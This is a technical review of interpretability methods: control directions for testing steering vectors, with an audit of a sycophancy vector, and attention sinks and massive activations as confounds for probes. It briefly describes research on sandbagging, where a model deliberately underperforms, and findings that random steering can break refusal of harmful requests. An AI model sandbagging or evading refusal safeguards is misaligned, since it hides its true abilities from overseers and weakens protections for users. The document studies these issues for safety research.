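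*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares how attention heads vary together when a model answers honestly and when the same model, with unchanged weights, underperforms. It finds systematic differences and uses them to look for ways to recover the suppressed ability. A large recovery is good evidence that the model already had the ability, provided the intervention doesn't supply the answers. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a different intervention might have worked.

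## Comparing a steering vector with control directions

Even if a steering vector changes a behaviour without lowering benchmark scores, many other vectors might have done the same. Researchers test this by repeating the experiment with control directions, which are comparison vectors applied in the same way. If the controls change the behaviour just as much, the result is weak evidence of what the real vector represents. If they change it less, the conclusion depends on how much they had in common with the real vector.

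### Four kinds of control

| Control | What it shares with the real vector | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Length | Where it points, and how much it disrupts the model |
| Random direction in the main activation subspace | The few directions along which activations vary most | Where it points within that subspace |
| Direction from sign-flipped pairs | The examples and the averaging | Which member of each pair counts as showing the behaviour |
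| Direction matched on off-target KL | The disruption of unrelated prompts | Length, and where it points |

The first control, a random direction, is the most common and the easiest to beat. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.014 in 5,000 dimensions. A random direction is therefore almost at right angles to the steering vector, and to nearly everything else the model represents.

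Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a random direction may also be one the model hardly uses. The second control avoids this by mixing only the first few principal components of the activations.

The third control reuses the contrast pairs. CAA always subtracts each pair in the same order. For this control, researchers reverse the order for each pair with probability one half, then average the differences and rescale the resulting vector. The texts and the rest of the procedure stay the same, but the order of subtraction no longer depends on which text shows the behaviour.

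For the fourth control, researchers take a direction from any of the other three families and adjust its length until it changes the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

### Equal length and unequal disruption

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the steered probabilities p_c have moved from the original ones, p₀:

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln( p₀(y) / p_c(y) )

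The sum runs over every possible next token y. A KL of 0.1 means that the steered model assigns about 10% less probability, as a geometric average, than the original model does to tokens sampled from the original model.

Suppose researchers add cv to an activation, where v has length 1 and c is the strength. Let g be the rate at which a token's log-probability changes as the activation moves along v, and k the rate at which g itself changes. Each token has its own g and k. We can derive the KL for small c in four steps:

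1. The steered log-probability of each token is approximately ln p₀ + cg + ½c²k.
2. Substituting this into the definition gives KL ≈ −c Σ p₀g − ½c² Σ p₀k.
3. The probabilities have to sum to 1 at every strength, which forces Σ p₀g = 0 and Σ p₀k = −Σ p₀g².
4. The first term therefore disappears, leaving KL ≈ ½c² Σ p₀g².

The sum in the last step is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probabilities along v. The usual way to write it is vᵀFv, which gives

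KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the activation shifts slightly in any given direction.

If two directions have length 1, with vᵀFv = 0.02 for the first and 2 for the second, a push of length 0.3 gives a KL of ½ × 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0009 along the first and 0.09, or 100 times as much, along the second. Producing a KL of 0.1 would take a push of about 3.2 along the first and 0.32 along the second. If the steering vector resembles the second direction and the random controls resemble the first, researchers who match their lengths would be comparing a disruptive intervention with several that barely change the output.

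Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match every direction on KL. (They are a different team from the Luo and colleagues who studied attention rerouting.) Their formula for the resulting change in a behaviour score s is

Δs ≈ √(2·KL) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. With KL fixed, the effect depends on how much v moves the behaviour relative to how much it disrupts everything else, and this is what a test of specificity should compare.

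Both formulas are approximations for small pushes. To test how far they hold, Luo and colleagues built directions with a known alignment to ∇s. Raising the alignment from 0.02 to 0.20 should have increased the effect about tenfold if vᵀFv stayed the same, but the effect grew only from 1.70 to 4.27. The comparison is still fair at the strength they used, but the directions may compare differently at another strength. The match also depends on which unrelated prompts are chosen, since a direction that barely affects those prompts could be far more disruptive on others.

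### How many control directions are enough

The p-value has the same formula as in the comparison of probes on trained and untrained networks. If k out of B control directions do at least as well as the real vector, p is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so it can't fall below 1/(B + 1) even when no control matches the real vector. The extra 1 counts the real vector. If the real vector were interchangeable with the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking.

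Each extra test is another chance of a lucky result, so testing against several families of control directions makes the requirement stricter. SteerCheck uses Holm's correction. With three tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

| Controls per family | Smallest p, one family | Smallest adjusted p, three families |
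|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0476 | 0.1429 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0297 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 for the adjusted p-value. Their first run used 100 controls per family, which was too few for even a steering vector that beat every control to pass, so they increased the number to 320. More controls give a finer p-value but don't make up for a small set of test questions, because every direction is scored on the same questions.

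### SteerCheck's audit of a sycophancy vector

The main audit in SteerCheck tests a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. SteerCheck matched all directions to a KL between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour scores. It then measured how far steering moved the model from the sycophantic answer towards the other one on 128 questions, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The real vector moved it by 4.232 on average, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 69.

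| Control family | 95th percentile of control effects | Controls at or above 4.232 | Adjusted p | Spread of cosines with the real vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random in the top 8 components | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped pairs | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

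The vector beat both random families but narrowly failed against the sign-flipped pairs. Four of the 320 sign-flipped directions beat it, which gives p = 5/321, or 0.01558. This is the largest of the three p-values, so it needs no correction. If only two had beaten it, p would have been 3/321, which is below the 0.01 threshold. The data are compatible with anywhere from about 0.3% to 3% of all such directions beating the real one.

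The steering vector beat ordinary random directions by a wider margin. The best of the 320 reached 2.776, about two-thirds of the steering vector's effect. The second family of controls came much closer, probably because its directions came from eight dimensions that contained most of the steering vector. If the vector lay entirely within those dimensions, its cosines with random directions there would have a spread of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured spread was 0.338, which implies that about 91% of the vector's squared length lay there. These controls therefore tested whether the vector outperformed other directions in the same small subspace, which is a harder test than beating directions from the whole space.

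Luo and colleagues also required the vector to steer consistently. They ranked its effects on the 128 questions and took the seventh smallest, which is close to the fifth percentile. This was −1.5, so steering made the model at least 1.5 logits more sycophantic on at least seven questions. The adjusted p-values against the three families of control directions were 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. Undoing the correction shows that 310 of the ordinary random directions, 139 of the directions in the top components and 84 of the sign-flipped ones did at least as well by this measure.

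Most random directions probably beat the vector here because they had small effects on every question, including the worst ones. A vector can represent a behaviour and still backfire on some prompts, so this result is stronger evidence against the vector's reliability than against its specificity. The team also hadn't measured how often the consistency test would detect a vector that should pass. They conclude that the audit failed to establish specificity, but they don't treat it as evidence that the vector has no specific effect.

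### Why sign-flipped directions resemble the original

Randomly reversing half the pairs should cancel what they have in common, and it mostly does. But it also cancels everything else, so rescaling the vector scales whatever is left back up, including any remainder of what the pairs have in common.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. Each activation difference has length 10, with a component of length 6 along a direction shared by all pairs and a component of length 8 along a direction unique to that pair. The unique directions are perpendicular to one another.

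1. In the ordinary average, the shared part stays at 6. The peculiar parts partly cancel and leave 8/√100 = 0.8. The vector points almost exactly along the shared direction.
2. With random signs, the shared parts also cancel, typically leaving 6/√100 = 0.6, in either direction. The peculiar parts leave 0.8 as before.
3. The sign-flipped vector has length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so its cosine with the shared direction is typically 0.6 or −0.6.
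4. Rescaling makes the vector longer and leaves the cosine unchanged.

With 10,000 pairs, the two parts would shrink to 0.06 and 0.08, but the cosine would still be 0.6, so collecting more data doesn't make the control less similar to the original.

Luo and colleagues give a general form of this. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, and u is the real steering vector scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosines is approximately

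A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over all the pairs. A is the typical part of a pair's difference that lies along the steering vector, relative to its whole length. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577. The team checked the formula on 21 combinations of dataset, layer and model, all from two Qwen series. It tracked the simulated spread closely (correlation 0.979, average error 0.075), and the spread was never below 0.440.

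The test is least able to distinguish the steering vector from the controls when the pairs agree most closely. If A were 1, every pair would point along the same line, and each control would be an exact copy of the steering vector or its exact opposite. About half the controls would then tie with the steering vector, so it could never pass, however specific it was. If A were near 0, the controls would be almost at right angles to the steering vector.

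The vectors that fail this control may also be the ones that steer best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared CAA vectors on 36 two-option datasets and found that closer agreement between the activation differences predicted more reliable steering. A vector from an unusually good dataset could therefore fail this control because of the same agreement that makes it steer well.

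In the sycophancy audit, all four sign-flipped directions that outperformed the real vector closely resembled it, with cosines of 0.804, 0.858, 0.866 and 0.929, so their better performance is weak evidence against the vector. The p-value can still be valid, since that depends on whether the two members of each pair would be interchangeable if the vector captured nothing systematic. But the test partly compares the vector with versions of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

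### How close a direction has to be

The team reconstructed all 960 control directions and grouped them by their cosine with the steering vector. This analysis came after the results and wasn't part of the original plan.

| Average cosine | Average effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
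| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 4.23 | 100% |

The direction matters, because the effect rises with cosine throughout and changes sign. Reversing the real vector also moved the score by −3.898. But a direction with a cosine of 0.30, about 73 degrees from the steering vector, still had 73% of its effect. Many quite different directions would therefore also beat those with cosines near zero, so passing that test doesn't identify this vector as the model's representation of the behaviour. The groups mix the three families, which differ in more than their cosines, so the table can't show that alignment alone caused the rise.

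Directions at right angles to the steering vector still had more than a quarter of its effect. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so any effect that reverses with the sign should average out to zero. The remaining effect doesn't depend on the sign, and is the kind that the opposite-sign test isolates. In this model, disturbing layer 28 in almost any direction slightly reduced measured sycophancy.

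### Can any vector pass?

A test that every vector fails is uninformative, so Luo and colleagues ran their full procedure on two vectors they expected to do better. One was meant to make the model continue English text in French, and the other to make its output less toxic. They tested both on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items and 999 controls per family. The French vector passed on both models, but the toxicity vector passed only on DeepSeek.

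These passes show that both the consistency requirement and the threshold can be met. They are weaker evidence about the failed comparison in the sycophancy audit, because the sign-flipped controls were built differently. The team reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, instead of deciding each pair by an independent coin toss as in the audit. In the worked example with a shared part of 6 and a peculiar part of 8, this would cancel the shared part completely and reduce the cosine to zero. Balanced flipping probably makes the control much easier to beat when the pairs agree closely, so we don't know whether the French vector would have passed the version that the sycophancy vector failed.

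None of the three passes was robust, either. Each became uncertain when the team slightly relaxed the assumption that the two members of a pair are interchangeable.

### Average effects and their spread

*How Far Can You Steer?* tested many more vectors, with fewer control directions for each. It compared each of the 109 distinct steering settings within its capability limits with 20 directions from each of three families. For the KL-matched family, it adjusted random directions until their effect on the next token, measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, was within 10% of the real vector's.

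CAA moved the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.081 to 0.168 on average, depending on the model, while the controls' averages ranged from −0.011 to 0.014. This difference isn't decisive, because the controls' averages would have been near zero almost regardless of what the individual control directions did.

Suppose a steering vector raises a score by 0.20, and four sign-flipped controls have cosines of −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 with it. If each control's effect is proportional to its cosine, the effects are −0.18, −0.06, 0.06 and 0.18. Their average is zero, even though one control reproduces 90% of the steering vector's effect. The effects of random directions also tend to cancel, because each direction is as likely as its opposite.

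The averages can also hide general damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* counts a change as positive when it goes in the intended direction, and it pools settings meant to raise a behaviour with settings meant to lower it. Damage that always lowers the score would count as a gain in one group and a loss in the other, and the two could cancel out. This doesn't undermine the CAA result, because damage can't produce a gain in both directions, but a control average near zero adds little support for it.

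The spread of the controls is more informative, because it shows how often a control comes close to the real vector. The paper reports how often the CAA effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls. Converted from percentages into counts, the results are:

| Control | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 22 of 23 | 29 of 32 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 24 | 105 of 109 |
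| Random, matched on off-target KL | 21 of 23 | 27 of 32 | 24 of 30 | 20 of 24 | 92 of 109 |
| Sign-flipped pairs | 22 of 23 | 17 of 32 | 21 of 30 | 19 of 24 | 79 of 109 |

Matching the controls to CAA on disruption removed 13 of CAA's 105 wins. We would expect this if random directions usually disrupt the model less than CAA does at equal length, because matching would then make them longer. The comparison is incomplete for Mistral, where the procedure found a suitable strength for only 82% of the controls, compared with at least 99% in the other three models.

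As in the Qwen3-14B audit, the sign-flipped pairs were the hardest controls to beat, even though their average was as close to zero as that of the equal-length controls. The paper doesn't report their cosines with the real vectors. If those cosines were distributed as in SteerCheck, about five of every 20 controls would have had a cosine above 0.5, and most sets of 20 would have included at least one above 0.9. In many of the 30 settings that fell short, the real vector may therefore have lost to a control that pointed in nearly the same direction.

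A vector no different from its controls would exceed the 97.5th percentile of 20 control draws about 5% to 10% of the time, not 2.5%, because that percentile is either the largest draw or a point between the two largest, depending on how it is calculated. That would be about 5 to 10 of the 109 settings. The observed counts are far higher, so the vectors as a group clearly differ from their controls. But 20 draws are too few to say this with much confidence about any single setting, and the paper presents these counts as descriptive.

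### When random directions change behaviour

Experiments on refusal seem to disagree about the effect of random directions. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) steered models by rotating activations instead of adding a vector. They chose a plane containing the refusal direction and rotated each activation's component in that plane to a chosen angle. As they varied the angle, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. When they used a plane spanned by two random directions, refusal changed little or not at all in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, refusal changed erratically, and the answers were often incoherent or irrelevant.

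Vu and Nguyen's result fits their conclusion that the plane has to be meaningful for the behaviour, but the random plane is a weak control. A rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane. In Qwen2.5-7B, where activations have 3,584 dimensions, a random plane typically contains √(2/3584), or 2.4%, of an activation's length, so even a half turn changes the activation by less than 5% of its length. The refusal plane probably contains more, because Vu and Nguyen built it from directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The control matched the angle of rotation but not the size of the change. A better control would use random planes that contain as much of the activation as the refusal plane does, or match the random and refusal rotations on off-target KL.

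Large random pushes, by contrast, can break a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation. A push of that size at right angles to an activation turns it by 37 to 63 degrees. Without steering, the models had refused every harmful request. With it, they complied with 2% to 27% of requests in the first version of the paper, depending on the model and prompt, and 1% to 13% in the conference version. The difference is a reason not to rely on the exact figures, but both versions found some compliance.

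Steering with random directions may have interfered with refusal, leaving the model to answer as it would have without safety training, so the rise doesn't mean that those directions represented compliance. Incoherent answers don't explain the rise, since the grader had instructions to count them as safe.

If the unsteered model complies with 0% of harmful requests, steering can only leave that rate unchanged or raise it, so random effects can't cancel out as they do for a score in the middle of its range. If a "compliance vector" then makes the model answer 10% of them, researchers have to compare that with the rate under random directions of the same strength, not with zero. The same applies to any behaviour that the unsteered model always or never shows.

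### Confounds that survive every control

All four families of control directions test whether the real vector has a larger effect than some set of alternatives, but not what the vector represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, vectors that mostly encoded an answer letter had much larger effects than random vectors of equal length, so they would have easily passed a random-vector control.

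Sign-flipping has the same limitation. In the pairs used to build the Qwen3-14B sycophancy vector, the answer that resisted the user always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so reversing a pair reverses both the word and the behaviour. A vector that only made the model prefer "No" could therefore beat every sign-flipped control, and passing the test would not have shown whether the vector represented the word or the behaviour.

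Luo and colleagues tested for a related confound, where a vector makes the model contradict the user whether or not the user is right. They wrote two versions of 64 science facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right, and scored two models in two ways. Steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user, which sycophancy papers would normally report, in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right. We would expect that drop from a vector for disagreement rather than one for factual correction.

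The exception was Qwen3-14B when scored on complete answer options, where steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user without lowering the other score. But the gains came on facts where they didn't change the model's answer. The share of wrong users the model corrected fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, or one fact fewer out of 64.

When three people rated the models' free-form answers, steering increased DeepSeek's rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 17.2 percentage points without making it less accurate with users who were right. Qwen's rate rose by only 1.6 points. DeepSeek had looked contrarian when the team scored fixed options, so the evidence for what its vector represents depends on the answer format.

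## Attention sinks and very large activations

A few tokens and dimensions can dominate a measurement of a model's activations while having little to do with what the text says. In most language models, for example, later tokens give the first token a large share of their attention whatever word it is (an attention sink), and a few entries in its activation are far larger than the rest (massive activations). Both can make two sets of texts look different merely because the texts in one set are longer. But they can also carry real information, so researchers can't just discard them.

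### Why attention needs somewhere to go

An attention head's weights sum to one because the head divides the exponential of each token's score, z_j, by the total for all the tokens it can attend to:

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

Suppose a head responds to repeated names, and the text contains no names. Its attention must still add up to 100%. If the text has 100 tokens and they all have the same score, each gets 1%, and the head adds an average of the whole text to the residual stream. If many heads did this in many layers, the tokens' activations would become more and more alike.

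A sink avoids this. If the first token's score is 7 higher than the score shared by the other 99 tokens, it gets exp(7)/(exp(7) + 99), or 92% of the attention. If the head copies almost nothing from that token, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the head is effectively off for this text.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found sinks across many kinds of input, even in small models. They also trained models of up to one billion parameters with an attention formula that doesn't force the weights to sum to one. No sinks emerged in these models, so the constraint is at least part of the cause.

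OpenAI's gpt-oss models keep the usual formula but add a learned number b for each head:

a_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(z_k))

As MIT HAN Lab explains, this lets a head attend to no token. If b is 7 higher than the scores of all 100 tokens, the tokens together receive only 8% of the attention. Researchers therefore can't assume every model has the same sinks.

### The sink score

The sink score is the average attention that tokens give to the first token, taken over all heads in a layer:

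S = (1 / HN) Σ a(h, t)

Here H is the number of heads, N is the number of tokens, and a(h, t) is the weight that head h gives to the first token when it processes token t. A score close to 1 means that nearly all the attention goes to the first token.

The score is never zero, because the first token can attend only to itself and always contributes a weight of 1. The second token can attend to two tokens, the third to three, and so on. If every head spread its attention evenly, the score would be (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N.

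| Tokens in the text | Sink score with even attention |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

A short text therefore gets a higher score than a long one even if the model has no sinks. Researchers have to match the lengths of two sets of texts before comparing their sink scores.

### How massive activations form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early parts of the network write extreme values into a few dimensions of a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in layer 2 writes these values, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The layers in between barely change them. Anyone who probes or steers this model therefore has to account for massive activations at almost every layer.

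Whether a token develops massive activations depends much more on its position than on its meaning. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary, depending on the model, developed them when placed at the start of a text, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text, which moves it towards the direction that the MLP amplifies. Full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

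The link to sinks comes from the rescaling before each layer, which is roughly

h̃ = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of dimensions. Take an activation with 4,096 dimensions, one of which has the value 1,000 while the others have values near 1. Rescaling turns the large value into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. In an ordinary token without the large value, the others would have stayed near 1. Nearly everything that distinguishes one first token from another therefore shrinks to 6% of its usual size, and the token has almost the same key vector in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key, and the token becomes a sink.

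Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found a single number that can switch off an attention sink. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is entry 894 of the input to the second layer's MLP. In a random sequence of five tokens, this entry was 8.807 for the first token, whose other entries were all below 2 in magnitude. For the other four tokens, it was between −0.763 and 1.029. When the entry is large, the MLP's output grows with the square of the entry and points along a nearly fixed vector, whose largest values reach about 400.

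The team then ran ten ordinary sentences through the model and overwrote this entry for the first token only. When the entry had its normal value, which averaged 8.81, the sink score in the next layer was 0.89. The score stayed near 0.89 for every replacement value down to about −2.5, then dropped to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations also disappeared.

Changing the entry can switch the sink off, but its normal high value doesn't seem necessary for the sink. Setting it to zero left the score near 0.89, even though the other tokens in the random sequence had values close to zero and no massive activations. The rest of the first token's activation presumably also contributes to the sink. Researchers who tested only zero, a common choice for ablation, would have wrongly concluded that the entry has no effect on the sink.

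The score of 0.46 is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the sentences are. If they have five tokens, evenly spread attention would give the same score, so the sink would be gone. If they have 20 tokens, 0.46 would be two and a half times the score for evenly spread attention.

### Sinks without massive activations

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but they can occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

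| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each attention layer and MLP | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra rescaling, with only queries and keys rescaled beforehand | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function instead of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
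| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Changing how the model rescales its activations cut the largest activation by 86% to 98% but left the sinks largely in place. Training without weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, yet sinks became less common. Very large activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but models can learn others.

It is less clear whether sinks can be removed without also shrinking the very large activations. Making attention heads smaller nearly eliminated sinks, but it also reduced the largest activation and made the model worse. Giving each head a gate controlled by the current activation removed nearly all of the sinks and very large activations, with little effect on perplexity.

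These results show that a search for large activations can miss a sink. But each of these models learned its sinks under the altered design, so researchers may not be able to remove the massive activations from a finished model and keep its sinks. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two disappeared together.

A search limited to the first token can miss other attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, which covers 11 model families, describes secondary sinks that arise mainly in middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. They attract less attention than the first token, but still a significant amount.

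### Averages over tokens

Researchers often average activations over all the tokens in a text before they fit a probe or compute a difference. Let T be the number of tokens, s the first token's activation, and μ the average activation of the others. The average over the whole text is

m = (s + (T − 1)μ) / T = μ + (s − μ)/T

If s is much larger than μ, this is approximately μ + s/T. If every text begins with the same token, s is identical in all of them, because the first token can't attend to later tokens. The term s/T then depends only on the text's length.

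In the salesperson example, a first-token value of 1,000 in one dimension separated texts of 20 tokens from texts of 40. A much smaller difference in length is enough to separate texts this way. If deceptive texts have 20 tokens and honest ones have 25, the first token contributes 50 to the average for deceptive texts and 40 to the average for honest ones, a gap of 10 regardless of content. Suppose deception and honesty also have a genuine difference of length 1, at right angles to s. The difference vector then has length √(10² + 1²), or 10.05, and 99% of its squared length comes from the sink. It points 84 degrees away from the genuine difference.

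A probe can score well this way even when the lengths overlap. If deceptive texts are equally likely to have any length from 15 to 25 tokens, and honest ones any length from 20 to 30, a probe that reads only the massive dimension ranks the shorter texts as more deceptive and reaches an AUROC of 0.85. It would reach the same score if the deceptive texts were replaced with unrelated texts of the same lengths.

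Matching the lengths of the texts doesn't help if they contain different numbers of sinks. If k of a text's T tokens are sinks with activation s, they contribute about ks/T to the average. When s is about 1,000 and T is 60, one sink contributes 17 and three contribute 50. A set of texts with more newlines, for example, could therefore have a different average activation even at equal length.

Reading a single token avoids the averaging problem, so Kumar's deception probes, which used only the last token of each answer, could not have picked up length in this way. But the last token may be a full stop. If that full stop has a massive activation in some answers and not in others, the probe may detect how the answer ends.

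### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two activations x and y is

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Each dimension contributes its own product xᵢyᵢ to the dot product, so one very large dimension can outweigh thousands of others. Two activations with 4,096 dimensions whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero. If we replace the same entry in both with 100, the similarity rises to about 0.71, and with 1,000 it rises to 0.996, even though the other 4,095 entries are as unrelated as before.

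This problem predates today's chat models. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported in *All Bark and No Bite* that one to five dimensions dominated cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These dimensions were often not the ones that mattered most for the model's predictions. Standardising every dimension gave a better measure of how similar the representations were.

Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in a newer model. In Llama 2 7B, tokens that were about to develop massive activations pointed in different directions before the early MLP amplified them. Afterwards, their cosine similarities were close to 1. This confirms that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity, but only for tokens with massive activations, whereas the 2021 finding concerned tokens in general.

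Cosine similarity can also mislead researchers who compare directions for different behaviours. Suppose they compute a deception direction and a sycophancy direction from activations averaged over whole texts, and in both datasets the texts with the behaviour are shorter. Each direction has a component of 10 from the sink and a genuine component of 1, and the genuine components are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity is then 100/101, or about 0.99, and the researchers might conclude that the model represents the two behaviours in the same way. If the sycophantic texts were longer instead, the similarity would be about −0.99, and the behaviours would look like opposites.

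Subtracting activations at a single matched token, as CAA does, avoids much of this. A component that both activations share cancels out.

### Tokens that attended to the same sink

A sink can also affect the activations of other tokens. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". It works in three steps:

1. Catch: a group of tokens gives most of its attention to the same sink.
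2. Tag: the head copies the same vector from the sink to every token in the group.
3. Release: the tokens carry this vector, the tag, in their residual streams, where later layers can use it to pick out the group.

The team shows how this could be useful with a small model that has to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, 7, the right answer is 5. In the first attention layer, the separator acts as a sink for the numbers after it and tags them with a large value in a second coordinate. The 4 and the 9 aren't tagged because they come before the separator and can't attend to it. The second layer then attends equally to the three tagged numbers and almost not at all to anything else, so its output is close to their average. The output approaches the exact average as the tag value grows.

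To look for the mechanism in a real model, the team ran prompts through Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. In one prompt, a head in layer 3 had two sinks. When the team projected the head's outputs onto their main principal components, the tokens fell into two groups according to which sink they had attended to. The grouping was still visible in layer 17.

A plot like this could easily mislead someone studying deception if the honest prompts put a newline before the answer and the deceptive ones do not. If the newline acts as a sink, it tags every token of the honest answers, and the plot shows two clean clusters labelled "honest" and "deceptive". Colouring each point by the sink its token attended to most, instead of by label, would show whether the clusters follow the sinks. The best evidence would come from texts that break the usual pairing of label and sink, such as honest answers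 without the newline.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence from Phi-3 is mostly visual, and it doesn't show by itself that later layers use the tags. They also compared three ways of removing half the model's weights. One method preserved the weight structure that produces sinks, while the other two lost some of the sinks. All three compressed models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt. As the number of examples rose to five, the model that kept its sinks scored higher than the other two. This fits the idea that tags help a model tell one example from the next, but other differences between the compression methods could also explain the gap.

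### Sinks that carry information

The later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks* (2025), reports that tags carry meaning as well as marking the layout of a text, so it may not be safe to treat them as noise. Probes could recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. The mechanism also appeared in reasoning models, where it involved more heads and explained more of the variation in activations.

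The first token can't carry information about whether the statement is true, because it comes before the statement and its activation is the same either way. A full stop at the end can attend to the whole statement, and later tokens that attend to the full stop may receive a summary. A truth probe that reads this summary might be detecting what the researchers hoped to find.

This also limits how much leaving out the sink tokens helps. Dropping the full stop from an average removes its own activation, but the tag it passed on remains in the tokens that follow. The probing result doesn't show whether the model uses the tags, and finding out would require intervening on them.

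The amount of attention a sink receives can also be informative, even when its activation is fixed. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SinkProbe, which uses sink scores to predict whether a model is hallucinating. The idea is that a model attends broadly to its input when it bases an answer on that input, but attends more to a few sinks when it relies on what it learned in training. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on popular datasets.

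SinkProbe computes its scores from attention weights alone, yet its classifier relied most on sinks with large value vectors (the vectors that a head copies from a token). This is a point in its favour, because these sinks change the activations of the tokens that attend to them and so could affect the answer. A sink with a value vector near zero mainly switches a head off.

The same paper shows mathematically that earlier attention-based hallucination detectors implicitly depended on sinks. Those detectors may really have worked, but perhaps not for the reason their developers supposed. Text length could still confound any detector of this kind. With even attention, the sink score falls from 0.29 to 0.18 as a text grows from 10 to 20 tokens, so a detector could appear to work only because hallucinated answers tend to be longer or shorter than correct ones.

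We can't infer from the hallucination result how much probes for deception, sycophancy or refusal depend on sinks. These probes usually read the residual stream rather than attention weights, and would need their own test.

### Steering at the sink token

Some steering methods add their vector at every token, including the sink. This usually changes the sink very little. A steering vector of length 40 that turns an ordinary activation of length 100 by 22 degrees would turn a first-token activation of length 1,000 by only 2.3 degrees.

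Many heads attend strongly to the first token, so even a small change in its value vector reaches every later token. Researchers can measure how much sinks contribute to a steering effect by steering at every token, at every token except the sinks, and only at the sinks. If steering only at the sinks produces most of the effect, the vector works mainly by adding a constant to the activations of the other tokens. The original CAA recipe avoids the first token because it adds the vector only after the user's prompt, but it still steers newlines and full stops in the answer, which can also be sinks.

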